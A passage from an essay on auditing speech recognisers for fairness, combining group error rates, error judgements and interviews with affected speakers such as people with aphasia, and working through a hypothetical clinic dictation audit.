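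A deliberating panel could bring these people together to hear evidence, question experts and give reasons for a decision. This would help most if Grgić-Hlača and colleagues are right that people mostly disagree about facts. The main objection is that confident members can dominate and organisers can steer the result through their choice of members and evidence. On a panel about speech bias, members may also take someone with a stigmatised accent less seriously when she speaks. Written statements and a secret final vote would help with this. Publishing the vote count and the minority's reasons would let everyone see whether the panel had split seven to five or agreed unanimously.

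## How can the kinds of evidence be combined in one audit?

A panel judging whether a speech recogniser is unfair needs to know its error rates, which errors do damage, and how speakers cope with them. Several research groups have proposed audits that would collect all of this, but few have carried one out.

Markl and Lai (2021), in *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition*, call for results by speaker group, a close reading of the errors and research into users' experience, all interpreted in their social context. They ran 13 lockdown diaries from the Edinburgh area through Google's recogniser. The word error rate (WER) averaged 46% for the six Scottish speakers and 41% for the five who spoke English as a second language. But one Scottish speaker had a WER of 88.9%, and without that person the Scottish average falls to 38%, below the second-language average. Markl and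 Lai read the errors and found them concentrated around hesitations and repetitions. An auditor with only the averages might have attributed to accent what was partly a difference in fluency. Markl and Lai also recommend interviewing users but report no interviews.

*A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers pair every overall score with at least one evaluation in which affected people decide what evidence matters, what counts as success and how to interpret the results. That evaluation could be a detailed study of a few people chosen to differ from one another.

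Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, propose a five-step procedure that nobody has tested yet. Auditors define the setting and its risks, then build a test set that includes idioms and switches between languages. They recruit fluent speakers of each variety, a technical evaluator and, where the stakes are high, a local expert. The evaluators label each failure by type, and the community members among them settle disagreements and write down their reasons.

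Such audits have been rare. Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues reviewed 44 publications for *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) and found no community-led audits in the technical literature. In *The case for stakeholder-driven AI auditing in automatic speech recognition*, a two-page article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Sloane, Schellmann and colleagues (2026) argue for audits driven by stakeholders. The same five researchers have also carried out an audit in which they consulted the people affected.

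### Three corrections to a standard audit

In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of 321 people with aphasia and 216 control speakers. They used six commercial recognisers in October 2023, some of which have since been replaced. In a standard audit, the average WER was 15% for speakers with aphasia and 7% for controls. The researchers then corrected three pitfalls they see in such audits.

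One pitfall is to clean up the text in only one way before scoring it. These are the averages over the six recognisers when different things are removed from both the output and the reference:

| Removed | Aphasia WER | Control WER | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.3 | 32.8 | 25.5 |
| Fillers | 25.3 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| Fillers, word fragments, repeated words and phrases | 22.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

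The WERs are higher than in the standard audit because they average over recordings, so short recordings count as much as long ones. Removing fillers halves the gap, and further cleaning makes little difference. But fillers probably don't explain the whole drop in WER. For Rev's recogniser, the control speakers' WER fell from 42% to 10%, which would require more than a third of their words to be fillers. The uncleaned texts may also have differed in punctuation or capital letters.

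Another pitfall is treating everyone with aphasia as one group. WER averaged 13% for fluent aphasia, 6 points above the controls, and 21% for non-fluent aphasia, 14 points above. The best product also depended on the type of aphasia. OpenAI's Whisper ranked third of six for anomic aphasia, a mild form, and last for global aphasia, the most severe.

Mei and colleagues also estimated how much of the gap remained after allowing for age, race, education, background noise, pauses and other factors. The average gap over recordings fell from about 11 points to 6.6. Pauses explain nearly three points of the original gap, because recordings of people with aphasia were 30% silence, compared with 18% for controls. The adjusted gap is more useful for finding causes, but the unadjusted gap better describes the service patients get, because pauses are often a symptom of aphasia.

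The remaining pitfall is to rely on WER alone, which counts an invented sentence only as extra words. The researchers found invented text in 56 of Whisper's transcripts and in none from the other services. Of those 56 transcripts, 53 were of people with aphasia. This was 1.2% of their recordings, compared with 0.2% for the controls, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. Whisper's WER differed only about twofold between the groups. The true ratio for invented text may be smaller, because the researchers checked only the 1,198 recordings with the worst automatic scores. An invented phrase affects the score of a short recording more, and recordings averaged 27 words for people with aphasia and 100 for controls.

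### What the community contributed

Seven members of a Boston University group for people with aphasia answered a survey about speech recognition. Five said it worked "moderately well" for them. Six also chose between five versions of a sentence, and all picked the cleanest, so the researchers used that version's transcription convention for the rest of the audit. The six wanted clean text for themselves, which is relevant to the argument by Choi, Teleki and colleagues that scoring against clean text can be unfair to people with aphasia. However, some participants were interested in fuller transcripts as a record of their progress in therapy.

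Mei and colleagues call their approach "community-driven", which seems generous, because the participants chose from a list the researchers had written and don't appear to have chosen the recordings or the measures. An earlier version, *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (2025), reports results that were on average similar to those of a standard audit. The most informative corrections were splitting up the group and looking for invented text, and the researchers could have made both without consulting anyone. The consultation mainly gave them a better reason to treat one kind of transcript as correct.

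### A worked example

Suppose a clinic wants patients to dictate an account of their symptoms before each appointment, so that the doctor can read it.

To choose the groups and harms to audit, the clinic meets patients with aphasia, patients who speak English as a second language and patients who speak African American English. The patients worry about wrong symptoms and drug names, having to repeat themselves and needing a relative to speak for them. Before anyone sees a result, the clinic and the patients agree that no group should have more than five extra serious errors per 100 accounts compared with other patients.

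The auditor sets the transcription convention. Doctors want readable text, so the main reference transcript leaves out fillers and repetitions. It keeps dialect grammar and expressions of doubt, and dialect speakers check it. The auditor also scores a sample against verbatim references and reports the range.

**Measure the disparities.** Forty patients from each group dictate five accounts each. The auditor averages over speakers and reports both differences and ratios:

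| Patients | WER | Difference (points) | Ratio | Accounts with a serious error (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 6% | – | – | 8 |
| African American English | 7% | 1 | 1.2 | 8 |
| English as a second language | 12% | 6 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Aphasia | 18% | 12 | 3.0 | 30 |

If individual patients' error rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, each difference has a 95% margin of about 4.4 points either way.

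**Informed raters judge the errors.** For the last column, doctors work with people who know each way of speaking. As in *WER is Unaware*, the doctors judge whether errors change their understanding of the patient. In an example from *Beyond WER* (2026), a patient could climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before feeling breathless, but the transcript said "three or four steps". The error affects only three of the 13 words, but it makes the patient seem gravely ill. The software makes 15 serious errors per 100 accounts from patients with aphasia and four per 100 from the comparison group, so it exceeds the agreed limit.

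The clinic interviews 12 people from each group, including the comparison group. Some of the interviewees have stopped using the software. Interviewers first ask what happened, then why, and they don't reveal the error rates beforehand.

If the clinic goes ahead with the launch, perhaps with a staff member to help patients with aphasia, it tracks everyone who starts using the software, including those who stop. It reruns the test recordings after every update. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) warns that clinicians short of time can easily miss transcription errors, so the clinic also checks a random sample of accounts.

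The clinic doesn't need every kind of evidence. It would need listening tests only if the software spoke, for example.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Main way of failing | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates by group | The recogniser gets more words wrong for one group | Unsuitable references or too few speakers | Rescore with a second convention; calculate margins over speakers |
| Judgements of transcripts | Certain errors change the meaning | Raters don't know the dialect or subject | Ask raters to paraphrase test sentences |
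| Listening tests | These listeners rate one voice higher | Listeners share a prejudice | Include real recordings of the same accent |
| Changing only the voice | The voice affects the response | The altered voice has flaws or a weaker accent | Use several voices per group and repeat each request |
| Interviews, diaries and surveys of users | A harm happens, and how | Unusual participants; mistaken beliefs about causes | Add a comparison group; ask about events |
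| Surveys about fairness | How far people agree | Answers depend on wording or wrong facts | Reword the question; ask again after giving the facts |
| Usage data | How often people repeat, correct or quit | Badly served people leave or adapt | Follow everyone who started |

### When the evidence conflicts

Health researchers often have to compare measurements with interviews. *Protocol for a mixed methods process evaluation for a randomised controlled trial*, a plan for a study of osteoporosis care, sorts pairs of findings into agreement, partial agreement, silence and dissonance. Silence means one source has no information on the point. An auditor could easily mistake silence for disagreement, for example if interviewers never asked about the problem.

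In the clinic, patients who speak English as a second language have twice the comparison group's WER. Suppose none of the 12 interviewed complains. The easiest first step is to check the gap by rescoring the stored transcripts and listening to the recordings with the most errors. If the gap remains, the clinic should find out whether the interviews missed the worst-served patients, such as those whose children speak for them. Interviewers can then show patients their own transcripts, since some may not have complained only because they never read the text or blamed their own English for the errors. If patients still don't mind, the extra errors are probably mostly harmless. The raters' results are consistent with this, but counts of ten serious errors against eight are too small to rule out a difference of several points.

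Now suppose that several speakers of African American English say the software treats them unfairly, although their measured gap is only one point. The clinic could work through the possible explanations in this order:

1. The sample was too small. With a margin of 4.4 points, the true gap could be more than five points.
2. The test was unrealistic. Patients may have used a more careful voice than usual, or the accounts may have left out names and words that the software gets wrong.
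3. The references or raters missed errors in the dialect.
4. The harm doesn't show up in the WER. Patients may need more attempts, or the same error may hurt them more, as Wenzel's experiment with voice assistants suggests.
5. The cause lies elsewhere, such as a bad microphone at one site or a rude receptionist.

The last explanation is the most convenient for the clinic, which is a good reason to test the others first. Even if it's correct, the patients' accounts of what happened to them are still evidence of a problem the clinic should fix.

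Moffatt, White and colleagues (2006) examined a conflict of this kind in *Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research*. In a trial with 126 people over 60, advice on claiming welfare benefits had almost no measurable effect on health or social outcomes. But in 25 interviews, the 14 people who had gained money described considerable benefits. The researchers checked the quality of each study, whether the samples were comparable, whether the advice had worked as planned and whether both studies covered the same outcomes. They also collected more data. Many people had received the money too recently for it to affect their health, and the questionnaires didn't cover outcomes such as staying independent. The researchers reported both results instead of choosing one. The interviews can't prove that the advice caused the benefits, but they gave the researchers good reasons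 to change what they measured.

Raters can also disagree with the people affected. Suppose a man with aphasia says "I, I can, can dress, slow", and the software transcribes this as "I can dress slowly". The doctors call the change harmless, but he objects that it hides his difficulty speaking. The clinic should first make sure that both sides have heard the recording and read the whole account. It should then ask whether either side knows something the other doesn't. He knows what he meant, and the doctors know whether the change could affect his treatment. The two sides may also have different uses for the record in mind. For example, he might need it to support a claim for disability benefits.

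The clinic should also ask other people with aphasia, because they may disagree with him. In workshops described in *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), most educators in Hawai'i found an AI example about pineapple picking offensive, but some didn't see it as biased. The paper recommends recording people's reasons instead of treating such differences as mistakes. If the disagreement remains after all this, it is probably about values, and the clinic should publish both views. Cunningham and colleagues would let evaluators from the community make the final decision. Giving them the final say seems right for questions of meaning and dignity, but less so for deciding whether a wrong dose is dangerous.

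### Is it worth the trouble?

There is little direct evidence that involving communities finds harms that an ordinary audit would miss. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes workshops in which 16 people recruited at a conference looked for harms to queer communities. The paper acknowledges that it can't show that the workshops found more than an ordinary audit would, because there was no such audit to compare them with. Researchers could test this by giving the same system to two teams, only one of which includes affected users.

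Such audits also take a lot of time. In the clinic's audit, recording 160 patients for half an hour each takes 80 hours. Transcribing 800 one-minute accounts might take another 80, and having two raters spend two minutes each on every account takes about 53. The 48 interviews could take 240 hours if each needs five hours, including analysis. The total is roughly 450 hours, which is too much for most small clinics. Several clinics could share the work or ask the supplier to pay for it, and they could reuse the recordings after each update.

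If every clinic chooses its own groups and harms, buyers can't easily compare products. It would help to have a fixed core that uses the same recordings, references and definition of a serious error for every product. Each clinic could then add its own questions. Developers might tune their software to the shared recordings, so the organisers would have to keep them private and replace some every year.

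Interviews are easy to quote selectively. A supplier could quote only contented patients, or a campaigner only angry ones. Auditors can reduce this risk by registering their main questions in advance, reporting how many people raised each theme and including people who disagreed. *Developing a Community-Based Model for the Adoption of Sustainable Menstrual Products*, a plan for a health study, commits its researchers to reporting conflicts between interviews and measurements instead of preferring one source. Auditors can still report unplanned findings if they label them as exploratory.

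The burden on communities is harder to reduce. Only about 0.06% of people have aphasia, according to Mei and colleagues, so researchers are likely to approach the same support groups repeatedly. Auditors should pay participants and avoid asking for information already available in existing recordings. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a public record of who contributed, on what terms, and what changed as a result. Contributors could keep earning money while their tests remained useful, and community representatives could pause certain features of a system within agreed limits. This is still a proposal, but it would give communities much more power than a survey does.

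Cunningham and colleagues warn that consultation can serve mainly to make a company look good. They want communities to be able to control how others use their recordings and to withdraw them. If a community is too small for a large panel, they advise researchers to make narrower claims and let its members settle disagreements. They also think a community should be free to refuse speech recognition altogether. If a support group refused, the clinic would have to offer its members another way to describe their symptoms.
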